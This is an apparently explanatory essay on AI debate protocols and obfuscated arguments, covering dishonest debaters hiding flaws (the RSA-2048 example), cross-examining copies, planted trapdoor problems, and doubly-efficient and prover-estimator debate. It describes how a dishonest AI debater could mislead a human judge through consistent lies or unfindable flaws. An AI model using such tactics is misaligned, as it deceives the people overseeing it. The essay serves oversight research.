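Suppose a car travels 60 kilometres at 30 kilometres per hour and returns the same distance at 60. The dishonest debater says that the car's average speed is 45 kilometres per hour, so the round trip takes 2 hours and 40 minutes. The debater knows from the arrival time that the trip took 3 hours, but it hasn't worked out what is wrong with the argument.

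The honest debater asks whether "average speed" gives equal weight to each kilometre or to each minute. If the copies say each kilometre, 45 is correct, but dividing the distance by this average doesn't give the travel time. If they say each minute, dividing by the average does give the travel time, but the average is 40, because the car spent two hours at the lower speed and one at the higher. Whichever answer the copies give, the honest debater can identify a false step that the dishonest debater missed.

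The same could happen in the iceberg debate if the dishonest debater used "displacement" in two senses without realising it. The copies don't have to know why a question matters.

These examples are consistent with the argument about computation. Their flaws were easy to find once the meaning was clear. In the RSA argument, every word was clear from the start, but finding the flaw still required an infeasible amount of computation. Fixing a meaning therefore helps when the honest debater can't find the flaw because the meaning is unclear.

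A dishonest debater that knows where its flaw is can still withstand questions. The debater who multiplied the two primes knew exactly which claim about factors was false, yet its copies could lie consistently. So the honest debater's ability to use the answers matters more than what the dishonest debater knows. To expose a false step, the honest debater must either be able to find it with a feasible amount of work after hearing the answers, or get answers that contradict each other. In an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater has no reason to contradict itself.

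### What the dishonest debater does know

The dishonest debater knows that its conclusion is false, and it may know that it built the argument to hide this. The honest debater can ask about both.

If the opponent asks the dishonest debater's copies whether RSA-2048 is prime, they can all say yes, just as an honest debater defending a true answer would. A confession would be strong evidence, but the copies have been trained to win and the rules give them no reason to confess. Saying yes also doesn't require them to invent details that might later conflict.

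The honest debater could ask how its opponent came to believe the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano considered whether obfuscated arguments might stand out because they differ from the reasoning that led the debater to its answer, but concluded that honest arguments can differ from it too. An expert may reach an answer through intuition or a familiar shortcut, then have to build a longer argument for a judge who doesn't share that experience. A truthful copy might therefore say that it saw the answer first and constructed the argument afterwards.

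Suppose 90% of dishonest debaters admit to constructing their argument afterwards, and 60% of honest ones do. A judge who initially thinks both kinds are equally likely should be only 60% sure that a debater who makes this admission is dishonest.

An invented history would be riskier. If one copy says that it began by testing small factors and another says that it began with a theorem about primes, the honest debater can quote the contradiction. A debater caught lying should lose, so the honest debater could win without anyone finding the flaw. The dishonest debater can avoid this risk by admitting that it constructed the argument for the judge and saying little about its original reasons. An honest debater may also have little to say about its reasons. Barnes told Filan that people often can't explain why they know something, and that a model may rely on a pattern it learned from many examples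 without remembering them.

An expert might find the argument suspicious even if the copies' answers are consistent. Barnes said that in mechanics she might notice that an argument looked "a bit fishy", because an argument from energy is usually simpler. In quantum physics, she would have no idea which ways of arguing were reasonable. One reader suggested that the honest debater start a new debate about whether its opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that the expert might have only a feeling that another approach would be cleaner, which is hard to justify to a judge.

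### What training would reward

Training might lead dishonest debaters to use obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano note that the benefit of such arguments was less obvious in free-form debates, because evasion and ambiguity already worked. Recursion and cross-examination are meant to make those tactics fail. If training rewards whatever still wins, obfuscated arguments become more attractive than the other ways of defending a false answer.

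Brown-Cohen and colleagues call obfuscation "a likely attractor state in some settings", since it emerged in the OpenAI experiments without anyone designing the debates to produce it. This is some evidence for their claim, but the debaters in those experiments were people thinking about strategy, so the results don't show how often a model in training would discover the same approach.

Training would not necessarily reward false answers more than true ones, either. If the judge can't distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones, each should win about half of the debates between them. The model would then have no incentive to be honest, but no special incentive to lie. Some other factor would have to favor one side, such as a false answer that sounds better to the judge. Building an obfuscated argument also takes skill, so a model may find it easier to defend the truth.

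Once a model has learned to build such arguments, they would rarely fail. In 100,000 debates over a tree with twenty levels, an honest debater who guesses has about a 9% chance of finding the false step even once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that such random challenges give too little information for efficient training, even though the honest debater has a small advantage on average.

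Another of the OpenAI rules, meant to stop dishonest debaters from repeatedly changing the subject, could make matters worse. Barnes and Christiano make a debater give up a small part of its score to choose which claim comes next. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can give up points at each level and regain them by winning. Against an obfuscated argument, it gives up points on a series of guesses and almost always loses, so it may learn not to challenge such arguments at all. If neither debater is willing to give up points, the debate ends and the judge has to decide without seeing any smaller steps.

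*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows how a false answer can survive when nobody refutes it, though its model doesn't include cross-examination. In one example, a debater repeatedly answers the same question, choosing between two possible answers and two possible arguments. One argument always leads the judge to the correct answer. With the other, the opponent's reply determines the verdict. The debater starts with a random choice and changes it only after losing. It has a one in four chance of starting with the false answer and the argument that leaves the verdict to its opponent. If the opponent then always gives the reply that supports the false answer, the debater never loses and keeps giving that answer.

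Such an opponent can still count as playing optimally if researchers judge it only by its losses in the worst case. In the worst case, it faces a correct and conclusive argument every time and loses whatever it says, so every strategy looks equally good. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the debates that the opponent could have won. It then learns to refute the false answer, and the expected number of wrong answers falls from at least a quarter of all rounds to at most 1.5 in total. This works because the opponent has an effective reply available, whereas against an obfuscated argument it would first have to find the flaw.

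## Testing a debater with problems whose answers the questioner has planted

A dishonest debater who says that none of a million ranges contains a factor of RSA-2048 is also claiming that it can tell whether a range contains one. The second claim is false for every range, so an honest debater wouldn't need to know where the factor is to expose it.

Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving suggested testing a debater with planted problems in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, which Brown-Cohen published in June 2024. The questioner invents a problem of the same kind whose answer it already knows, then gives the problem to a fresh copy of its opponent. Brown-Cohen and Irving call this a "trapdoor" instance, after the cryptographers' word for a secret that makes a hard problem easy. Unlike a saved copy, a fresh copy remembers none of the debate, so it doesn't know which number the debaters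 are arguing about.

### Made-up answers in a long argument

The proposal responds to a limitation of the 2023 protocols by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which require a debater to write out its whole argument in steps that people could check. A trained model may have learned shortcuts that make this impractical. It might reach an answer in a few steps that would each take a person a very long time to verify.

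Brown-Cohen and Irving let a debater use its own expert judgment as a single step, provided it can expand any such judgment into smaller steps when challenged. Suppose an argument relies on 1,000 judgments, and each expands into 1,000 steps that people can check. The fully expanded argument has a million steps, but if the debater expands only the one judgment its opponent picks, the total is 2,000. With three levels instead of two, the total is 3,000 instead of a billion.

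An obfuscated argument removes the saving in steps. If a dishonest debater makes up its 1,000 answers and nobody knows which one is wrong, the opponent needs all of them expanded, and the debate again takes a million steps.

### What the questioner can do with each answer

In the modified protocol, Alice makes an argument and Bob checks it. Either of them may be the honest one.

1. Alice writes out her argument, including an answer to every question it relies on.
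2. Bob can point to a step that he thinks is wrong, and the next round is about that step.
3. Alternatively, Bob can create a planted problem, along with a secret that lets him solve it quickly. He puts the problem to a copy of Alice with no memory of the debate.
4. If the copy gives a definite answer, Bob may make the planted problem the subject of the next round.
5. If the copy says that it doesn't know, Bob has to choose a step from Alice's original argument.
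6. The debate continues in this way until it reaches a single step, which the judge checks.

In the factoring case, Bob picks two large primes at random and multiplies them. This is easy even for numbers as long as RSA-2048. About one in 355 odd numbers of 1,024 bits is prime, so Bob has to test a few hundred candidates to find each prime. Nobody else can factor the product, and Bob can ask about a range that he knows contains one of its factors.

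As a small example, suppose four-digit numbers are too hard for the debaters to factor. Alice falsely claims that 8633 is prime, and says that each of several ranges up to its square root contains no factor. Bob multiplies 83 by 101 to get 8383, then asks a fresh copy of Alice whether 8383 has a prime factor between 81 and 90.

| The copy's answer | Bob's next move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | He continues with 8383 | Alice has to defend a false claim, and Bob knows exactly where it fails |
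| "Yes" | He can continue with 8383 and make Alice support her answer | Alice succeeds if she can find 83, but probably fails if the copy was guessing |
| "I don't know" | He has to choose one of Alice's claims about 8633 | He is back to guessing |

If the copy says "no", Alice has to split her claim about 8383 into claims about smaller ranges. Bob always picks the range that includes 83, until the judge divides 8383 by 83. With full-sized numbers, if the range contains 2<sup>1000</sup> numbers and Alice splits it into about a million parts each time, the debate likewise reaches a single number after 50 rounds. Bob picks the right part every time because he chose the factor himself. Against Alice's original argument, he would have about a one in a million chance of picking correctly in each round.

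A copy that guesses "yes" happens to be right, but Alice then has to say which part of the range contains the factor. If the range is divided into a million parts, another lucky guess is very unlikely. If the copy has found the factor, it has shown that Alice can do what her argument requires, so Bob has no reason to pursue the planted problem.

Bob can therefore win a debate about 8633 by catching Alice in a lie about 8383. This makes sense if Alice's argument about 8633 depends on her being able to find factors, because the test shows that she can't. The result still seems odd, and one reader of the post asked whether it was really the point of the test.

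### Two conditions

According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a test like this needs two things:

1. The questioner can generate a problem of the relevant kind together with a secret that makes it easy to solve, even though the debaters couldn't solve it otherwise.
2. The copy can't distinguish planted problems from the problems that really come up in debates.

Factoring easily meets the first condition. To meet the second, Bob has to choose his primes the same way as whoever made the number in the debate. If he picked two that were very close together, the copy could find them with a method that goes back to Pierre de Fermat. The first whole number above the square root of 8383 is 92, and 92<sup>2</sup> − 8383 is 81, or 9<sup>2</sup>, so the factors are 92 − 9 and 92 + 9. The method wouldn't work in practice for random 1,024-bit primes, which are almost certain to be too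 far apart.

The copy can benefit from Bob's carelessness just by noticing that the number is unusual, without solving the problem. It can then truthfully tell Bob "I don't know" while Alice keeps making up answers in the debate itself.

The second condition also concerns a range of possible problems, so a single famous number is a poor fit. A model may have seen RSA-2048 many times in training and recognise it at once. It could then distinguish the disputed number from any other number used in a test.

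### A hash function with a fixed output

The first condition can fail too. Brown-Cohen and Irving's counterexample uses a cryptographic hash function, h, which scrambles 2n bits into n bits. Computing h is quick, but finding an input that produces a chosen output should take about as long as trying inputs one after another.

The problem is a version of "proof of work", the kind of puzzle that Bitcoin miners solve. The solver is given a random n-bit string x and must find another n-bit string w such that h(x, w) equals a fixed string, say n zeros.

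To plant such a problem, Bob needs a pair (x, w) that produces the zeros and in which x looks like a random string. He can't choose w first and calculate a suitable x, because that would mean running the hash function backwards. Even if x could be any string, he would need about 2<sup>n</sup> attempts to find a pair that works, about as many as Alice needs to solve the problem. If n is 128 and his computer makes a trillion attempts per second, this takes about ten billion billion years.

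Planting becomes easy if the solver instead receives two random strings, x and y, and has to find w such that h(x, w) = y. Bob picks x and w at random, computes y = h(x, w), and gives the copy x and y while keeping w to himself.

| | Fixed output | Output that Bob can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Given | x | x and y |
| Find w such that | h(x, w) = 0<sup>n</sup> | h(x, w) = y |
| How Bob plants a problem | He searches for a pair (x, w) that gives n zeros | He picks x and w, then sets y = h(x, w) |
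| Evaluations of h | About 2<sup>n</sup> | 1 |

Bob's y depends on x and w, so it is not really random. But without w, no feasible computation can distinguish his pair of strings from a random pair, so the second condition also holds.

The hash example shows only that planting can be infeasible. It is not an obfuscated argument, because neither debater knows whether a solution exists. If h behaves like a random function, about 63% of strings x have a solution. Making w ten bits longer would bring the example closer to an obfuscated argument, because each x would then have about 1,000 solutions on average and both debaters could be almost certain that one existed. A dishonest debater could still deny, range by range, that there was a solution, and its opponent could neither find one nor plant a similar problem. This dispute is rather artificial. Brown-Cohen and Irving asked readers for a better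 example, in which a problem naturally breaks into hard parts that nobody can plant.

### Choosing the answer before the question

Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that planting works in the second hash problem because Bob is free to choose the output. The same freedom explains why planting works in some well-known computer science problems. For example, Bob can plant a clique, a group in which everyone knows everyone else, by taking a random network of acquaintances, picking some people and adding any missing links between them.

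A k-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each with k parts, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The solver has to decide which letters are true so that every condition holds. Bob can first choose which letters are true, then write conditions that fit his choice.

But this can leave clues to Bob's solution. Each part of a three-part condition is a claim that its letter is true or that it is false, so there are eight possible patterns. Bob's solution rules out only the pattern in which all three parts are wrong. If he chooses equally often among the other seven, each part agrees with his solution four times out of seven, or about 57% of the time. In an ordinary random problem, it would agree with any given solution half the time. A copy could count how often A appears as true and how often as false, and get a hint about its value in Bob's solution. To hide the solution, he would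 have to choose the patterns more carefully.

The general method has the same weakness. For any problem of the form "given x and y, find w such that M(x, w) = y", where M is a fast program, Bob can choose x and w and compute y. But he may not know how to choose them so that the problem looks like one that would come up in a debate.

### Shortest and longest paths

Brown-Cohen and Irving also considered a broader fix, which restricts the questions under debate. In many problems, a program M checks proposed solutions, and the question is whether any w satisfies M(x, w) = 1. Each such problem has an opposite, which uses a program ¬M that accepts whatever M rejects. The restriction would be

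P[(x, M)] < poly(n) · P[(x, ¬M)],

where P is the probability that a problem comes up and poly(n) is a polynomial in its length. In other words, no problem may be vastly more common than its opposite.

Planting would then be simple. Bob takes a problem and any w, and runs M on w. If M accepts w, he asks the original question, and if M rejects it, he asks the opposite one. In both cases w is a solution. His planted problems would come up with somewhat different frequencies from the real ones, but he could correct this by discarding some at random.

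An example with a road map shows why the restriction is unreasonable. Suppose the question is whether there is a route between two towns that uses at most ten roads and visits no town twice. Bob draws a route. If it uses seven roads, he asks whether there is a route of at most ten. If it uses fourteen, he asks whether there is a route of more than ten. Either way, he knows the answer is yes because he has drawn such a route.

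The first question is about the shortest path, which a computer can find quickly even on a large map. The second is about the longest path. Finding it is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A debater can be completely reliable about shortest paths and still have no feasible way to answer questions about longest ones.

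The restriction would require both kinds of question to come up in debates at comparable rates. Bounded debaters would then face many problems they couldn't solve. But if debates were only about shortest paths, a question about a longest path would stand out, and the copy would know that Bob had planted it.

### Why a copy can say "I don't know"

A reader of the post raised the more basic objection that the copy could answer "I don't know". Even a fresh copy would notice that it doesn't know the factors of Bob's number, so it wouldn't have to bluff. The rules don't discourage this answer either, because Bob then has to choose a step from Alice's original argument, as he would have without the test.

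Counting the answer against Alice would be unfair to an honest debater. Suppose Alice says that 8629 is prime, which is true. She knows from a fast primality test that every range up to its square root is free of factors. Bob, who is now the dishonest debater, asks a fresh copy of her about 8383. The test shows that 8383 is composite but not where its factors are, so the copy's honest answer is "I don't know".

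Under the current rules, an honest Alice is safe because Bob has to challenge one of her claims about 8629, and all of them are true. If the judge held "I don't know" against her, she would lose for telling the truth. The judge also can't use the answer to tell whether Alice is honest, because a dishonest Alice defending the false claim about 8633 can have copies that give the same answer about 8383.

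A planted composite resembles the number in the debate only if that number is also composite, and the debaters disagree about whether it is. Bob can't solve this by planting a prime, because a copy of either Alice would run the primality test and correctly answer that the range contains no factor.

The proposers agreed in their reply that they still needed an argument that the planted problem and the real one are about equally difficult. With that argument, if Alice's copies kept saying "I don't know" to similar problems, this would be evidence that she couldn't reliably answer the real one. But the proposers did not know how to state such an assumption in a useful form, so they did not know how to make the protocol work.

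Also asking about the real number might help in some cases, although Brown-Cohen and Irving did not suggest it. Suppose the number in the debate is a new product of two random primes, so that a fresh copy can't tell it from Bob's planted numbers. Bob asks one copy about a range from Alice's argument and another about a planted problem. The first copy has to say "no" to support Alice, and the second has to say something else to avoid a provable mistake. If copies say "no" to a share s of such questions, the chance that both give the answers they need is s(1 − s), which is at most 25%. With ten planted numbers, the chance is s(1 − s)<sup>10</sup>, which is at most about 3.5%.

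An honest Alice would pass this test when her number is prime. Her copies would run the primality test and answer "no" about 8629 and "I don't know" about 8383, and the judge would not penalize her for either answer.

But this version wouldn't work for RSA-2048 if the copies recognised the number. It could also be unfair to an honest debater who has found the answer after hours of work. A fresh copy hasn't done that work, so it might answer "I don't know" to the real problem and appear to contradict the debater. Giving the copy the debater's notes would solve this, but would also reveal which problem was real.

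A fair planted problem is harder to define in subjects such as physics. In Barnes's water pipe example, Bob could build a different pair of pipes, measure the pressures and ask a fresh copy of Alice which pressure is higher. A wrong answer would be some evidence that Alice can't apply Bernoulli's principle reliably. But honest physicists get tricky questions wrong too, and Bob could keep building pipes until he found a pair that confused them. The judge, who doesn't know the physics, would have to decide whether the new pipes were similar enough to the originals for the mistake to matter.

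### Later work

In the same reply, the authors said they already had a different protocol with better properties. They later developed prover-estimator debate, which does not need planted problems. In the July 2026 version of that paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not return to the idea of planting problems.

Two features of the 2024 proposal have counterparts in the later protocol. Brown-Cohen and Irving had suggested that designers of debates could use the fact that problems come from some natural distribution, such as a model's training data. The later protocol's guarantee against dishonest arguments is an average over such a distribution. The guarantee also depends on a limit to what Alice can distinguish, but here she must be unable to distinguish the truth from the probabilities that Bob assigns to her claims.

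UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a collection of research problems the institute would like others to work on, cites the 2024 proposal as previous research. It lists ten open problems about debate protocols, but none is to find a way to make planted problems work.

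## Arguments in which an error can be found without the debater's help

An honest debater can sometimes find an error by checking steps, whether or not its opponent knows where the error is. Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020 that a judge can trust an argument if even a random search would probably find any flaw in it. This can be true when the argument is small enough to search, or when its conclusion stays correct unless many of its steps are false. Saved copies are less important in these cases, and some protocols don't use them.

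### Arguments short enough to write out

One reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments beforehand. As the reader described it, the honest debater could then quote two passages from the dishonest debater's argument that contradict each other, or one that seems to have no support. In the second case, the dishonest debater would have to quote the sentences that support it. The judge would never read either argument in full.

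Barnes replied that this was close to how she imagined people would run debates in practice, but that it takes time proportional to the argument's length.

A full written argument provides most of the benefit of saved copies of the debater, because the debater finishes it before knowing which passage the opponent will attack. A saved copy could still explain what an unclear passage meant.

The class of answers that a judge can trust on this basis is called MA, after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power and may be lying. Arthur, the judge, has limited time and can use random numbers. Merlin gives Arthur a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it. If the correct answer is "yes", some proof leads Arthur to accept with a probability above two thirds. If it is "no", every proof has less than a one in three chance of being accepted. Arthur can repeat the check to make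 mistakes rarer. He never questions Merlin, so the proof has to contain everything he needs.

Arthur can use random numbers to check some statements faster than he could work them out. Suppose the proof gives the product of two tables of numbers, each with a thousand rows and a thousand columns. Multiplying the tables in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Arthur can instead pick a random list of a thousand zeros and ones, multiply it by the second table and then by the first, and check whether multiplying the original list by the claimed product gives the same result. This takes about three million multiplications. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so it passes ten such tests less than one time in a thousand.

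Barnes and Christiano see little need for an elaborate debate when the judge has the resources to have every step checked. Both debaters could write out their whole proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through them.

Some arguments of this kind are now enormous. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about a hundred mathematicians. Dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff produced about 43.1 million lines in 24 days in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

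*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that Lean's kernel, the part of the program that tests each inference, checked every logical step. The team also found a problem in a published argument for one of the theorems involved and had to prove that theorem another way. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news article, the line-by-line work turned up 34 major deviations in the human arguments. One was a false step in a proof Walter published in 1986, which fails for a particular group with 58,800 elements. If Walter believed the step, asking him which part of his proof was wrong would not have exposed the error, which was found by checking every step.

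The Lean proof has about 41 times as many lines as a twenty-level tree has statements at the bottom. With thirty more levels, the proof would be about a billion times longer, and the agents would need about 70 million years to write it at the same speed.

The false argument about RSA-2048 is also far too long to write out. To complete it, the dishonest debater would have to rule out every possible factor up to the number's square root, which has 309 digits. If the rules required complete arguments, the dishonest debater would lose, whereas the honest debater's proof based on Fermat's test is short enough to give in full.

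Honest experts outside mathematics would often lose under the same rule. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident of an answer far more often than they can write an argument that lets a layperson check it. Lean can't check a step such as "this study has no serious flaw", because that requires someone's judgment.

### Rechecking every step

Doubly-efficient debate, a family of protocols from 2023, allows an error to be found without the help of the debater who made it. It is called doubly efficient because honest debaters need only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob checks each one, and if he disputes a step, the judge looks only at that step. People could have judged any of the steps, and the debaters have learned to predict those judgments. Bob can therefore find a false step even if Alice made up her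 whole argument and does not know where it fails.

During training, people rate the disputed steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose running the same debate after training without the human raters, and trusting Alice's answer unless Bob objects. Bob's silence is good evidence for her answer here because he could have checked everything.

Human judgments are often uncertain, which makes the protocol more complicated. In the review of research on caffeine, suppose Alice estimates that 75% of people would see a serious flaw in a certain study. The review can't continue until the study is either in or out. The protocol makes a random draw that excludes it 75% of the time. If Alice made the draw herself, she could exclude whichever studies she liked, and so could Bob if it were left to him. Copies of both debaters therefore supply the random numbers:

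1. Alice states the probability that the answer to the current step is "yes".
2. Alice asks a copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a copy of Alice for another.
3. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point.
4. The answer is "yes" if the result is no higher than Alice's probability, and "no" otherwise.
5. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it to dispute her probability.
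6. If he stops it, people rate that step, and Alice wins if her probability is close enough to the share who say "yes".
7. If Bob never stops the debate, the answer to the last step is the verdict.

If Bob's copy picks 0.81 and Alice's copy picks 0.62, the sum is 1.43. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.43, which is below 0.75, so the review excludes the study. If Alice's copy had heard Bob's number first, it could have picked 0.09 to make the total 0.90 and keep the study in. Because neither copy hears the other's number, neither can control the result. As long as one of them picks uniformly at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the other picks.

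The copies only generate fair random numbers. Nobody asks them what a statement meant or looks for contradictions between them. A trusted source of random numbers would work just as well, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues use one in the version of the protocol they verified in Lean.

The amount of work this protocol requires depends on K, a number that measures how quickly small errors add up. If the probabilities of individual judgments change by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K points. When Bob disputes a step, the number of human judgments the judge needs grows with K<sup>2</sup>, but not with the length of the argument.

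The published constants work for a proof but are impractical for an experiment. Even when K is 1, they require about 20 million human judgments of the disputed step. With that many judgments, a true claim wins at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%. If the judge ran the debate 101 times and went with the majority, the result would be right about 98% of the time.

K can also be very large. If an argument has a million uncertain steps and fails when any one of them fails, K is about a million. The protocol saves the judge work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which here is a thousand. So a long chain of uncertain steps is a problem even when Bob can recheck each one.

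Bob may also let small biases pass. In an example from Holland and colleagues, Alice argues correctly that a bridge is unsafe, but she also shifts each of her probabilities slightly to suggest that neglected maintenance was the cause. When K is 1, shifts below about 0.04 percentage points almost never lead an honest Bob to object, and they change her chance of winning by at most about 1.3 points. The random numbers from the copies don't prevent this, because Alice biases the probability she states without changing the draw. Holland and colleagues propose checking the average error over many steps. Over a hundred steps, this check can detect a steady bias ten times smaller.

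### Arguments that fail only if many steps fail

Bob can't recheck every step in a very large argument tree. But if Alice needs many false steps to reach a false conclusion, he can still catch her by checking steps at random.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that counts as true if most published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, so a majority is 50. Alice marks each paper as supporting the claim or not, and Bob picks at random from those she marked as supporting it.

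| If the claim is false | Alice marks 66 papers as supporting it | Alice marks 50 papers as supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest papers she can have marked wrongly | 17 | 1 |
| Chance that one random check finds such a paper | About 1 in 4 | 1 in 50 |
| Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | 10 | 48 |
| Checks needed to be certain | 50 | 50 |

Neither Bob nor Alice has to know which papers she marked wrongly. She may have marked all 66 without opening one. In the first case, ten checks are usually enough, although Bob would need 50 to be certain. In the second case, he has to check all 50 to be certain, because a single wrong mark is enough to create a false majority.

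The sensitivity of an argument, written ρ, measures how well random checks work. To calculate it, Bob gives every subclaim a weight t<sub>i</sub> of zero or more. The weights must satisfy

∑<sub>i in B</sub> t<sub>i</sub> ≥ 1

for every set B of subclaims that would change the conclusion if Alice's answers to all of them were wrong. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. If Bob picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one that Alice answered wrongly.

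With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 errors to lose the majority, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17. The sum of the weights, ρ, is then 66/17, or about 3.9, and it approaches 4 for larger collections in which two thirds of the papers support the claim. With 50 supporting papers, one error is enough to lose the majority, so each paper gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. When an argument needs all of its subclaims to be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims.

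In the protocol, Alice and Bob first agree on a limit for ρ. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers all of them. Bob calculates ρ, and if it is over the limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random according to the weights, which Alice then has to split. After d rounds, a person checks a single small claim. If Alice's original answer was false, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>, so it takes roughly ρ<sup>d</sup> debates to be fairly sure of catching her.

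| | Each claim needs a majority, with two thirds in support | Each claim needs both of its parts |
|---|---|---|
| Subclaims per claim | 99 | 2 |
| Levels | 5 | 20 |
| Claims at the bottom | About 9.5 billion | 1,048,576 |
| Sensitivity ρ | About 4 | 2 |
| ρ<sup>d</sup> | About 1,000 | 1,048,576 |

The first argument is about 9,000 times larger than the second, but much easier to check. The second has the same structure as the obfuscated argument built from coin tosses, and Bob can do no better than guess.

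Alice commits to a written answer to every subclaim before she knows which one Bob will pick, so this protocol doesn't use saved copies. A copy might still be useful if the debaters later disagreed about what it means for a paper to "support" a claim.

Li and colleagues think the limit on ρ is natural for questions that depend on human judgment. They argue that people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on a vague judgment at every step and collapses if any one of those judgments is wrong. This is persuasive for a review of 99 papers but less so for a legal contract, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention.

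Mathematical proofs can also fail because of a single error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for the others. This would work well if every important argument were either a formal proof or a body of partly independent evidence, but the arguments about icebergs and water pipes are neither. Every step in them has to hold, as in a proof, but the steps are in ordinary language and a person has to judge them.

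### Whether questioning copies could reduce the cost

In their proof that no protocol can do much better, Li and colleagues treat an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker who sees the whole argument tree and can talk to Alice without limit, but can learn about human judgments only by asking for them. If the checker is to be wrong with a probability of at most ε, it needs at least

(1 − 2ε)ρ<sup>d</sup>

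human judgments. For a tree with twenty levels in which every claim needs both of its parts, a checker who is right 90% of the time needs about 839,000.

The proof compares two situations:

1. In the first, every step is as Alice describes it and her conclusion is true.
2. The checker can ask for only m judgments. There must then be some set of steps at the bottom that would overturn the conclusion if they were different, but that the checker has at most an m/ρ<sup>d</sup> chance of looking at.
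3. In the second situation, those steps are different and everything else is the same, so Alice's conclusion is false.
4. Alice follows the same strategy in both. Unless the checker happens to look at one of the changed steps, it sees and hears exactly the same things and reaches the same verdict.

The last step of the proof also applies to saved copies, though Li and colleagues do not discuss them. If every copy follows Alice's strategy, the copies give the same answers in both situations, so questioning even a thousand of them doesn't help the checker tell the situations apart. A dishonest Alice only needs her copies to answer as an honest debater's copies would if the claim were true. Cross-examination can still catch an Alice who gives inconsistent answers, but the bound concerns Alice's best strategy.

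The bound counts both the judgments people make and Bob's predictions of human judgments. It therefore doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, in which people may judge only one step but Bob has already gone through all of them. Li and colleagues note that using that protocol on a whole argument tree would take time proportional to the number of claims at the bottom, which is infeasible in most cases.

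The bound also assumes that each claim at the bottom is a separate question and that nobody can predict the answers from how people's judgment works. The argument about RSA-2048 is different because its smallest steps are calculations, and Fermat's test can show that one of them is wrong without anyone checking the steps themselves. A judge can use the methods of interactive proofs on calculations, but Li and colleagues think these methods are unlikely to work for human judgment because they would require something like the code behind a person's opinions.

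A bounded Alice might also be unable to follow the strategy the proof gives her. To answer every question as an honest debater would, she might need to do calculations that are beyond her. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could exploit this. Planted problems were an attempt to do so.

### Prover-estimator debate and Barnes's objection

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol in which Bob gives probabilities for Alice's subclaims, can also handle flaws that neither debater can find. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice has to choose a subclaim and say whether his probability is too high or too low. She will probably choose a true one, for which Bob's estimate is ten percentage points off. If she splits that subclaim in the same way, his next estimates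 can be off by about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she earns less if she hides the flaw more deeply.

In the last round of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, Alice must provide the relevant piece of her proof without seeing the rest of the debate. This is much like questioning a saved copy of her, because she can't adapt her answer to the dispute without knowing what Bob has said. A person then judges that piece.

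Bob's task becomes much harder as the number of subclaims grows, because he needs a probability for every combination of answers. The bound on his computing includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup> for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten, and a 90-digit number for 99 papers. His best strategy also depends on how Alice plays. The protocol by Li and colleagues avoids both problems, since Bob only calculates the weights and picks at random, and the same honest strategy works however Alice plays.

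Both protocols reject true arguments that are too sensitive. Barnes praised the technical work behind prover-estimator debate but wrote in reply that she didn't think it solved the examples in the original post about obfuscated arguments. She had always thought of the problem as one of completeness. She and Christiano had wanted a way to tell honest arguments with long chains of necessary steps from obfuscated ones, but these protocols reject both.

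One of Barnes's two reasons for hope was that an honest debater might usually be able to find a sturdier argument. She thought the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Suppose an expert has five separate arguments for an answer, each with four necessary steps, and the judge accepts the answer if at least three of the arguments hold. If the answer is false, at least three of the arguments must contain a false step. An opponent who picks an argument at random, and then one of its steps at random, has at least a 15% chance of finding a false step. With a single chain of twenty necessary steps, the chance could be as low as 5%.

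Such arguments may not always exist. Barnes's example, which came from Christiano, is a model that teaches itself to translate. It may translate a sentence correctly but have no short or robust argument that the translation is correct.

Barnes also hoped for a protocol that could determine whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. They would know for a proof about a primality test but not for the claims about factors of RSA-2048. If the judge could verify which case applied, an honest debater could win with a long and fragile argument in a subject it understands well. Barnes did not say how such a protocol would work.

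## What experiments with people and language models have tested

Researchers at OpenAI tried cross-examination in debates between people in 2019 and 2020, and found obfuscated arguments in the same debates. Most later experiments have used language models and are larger and better controlled, but they address other questions.

### Physics debates with people

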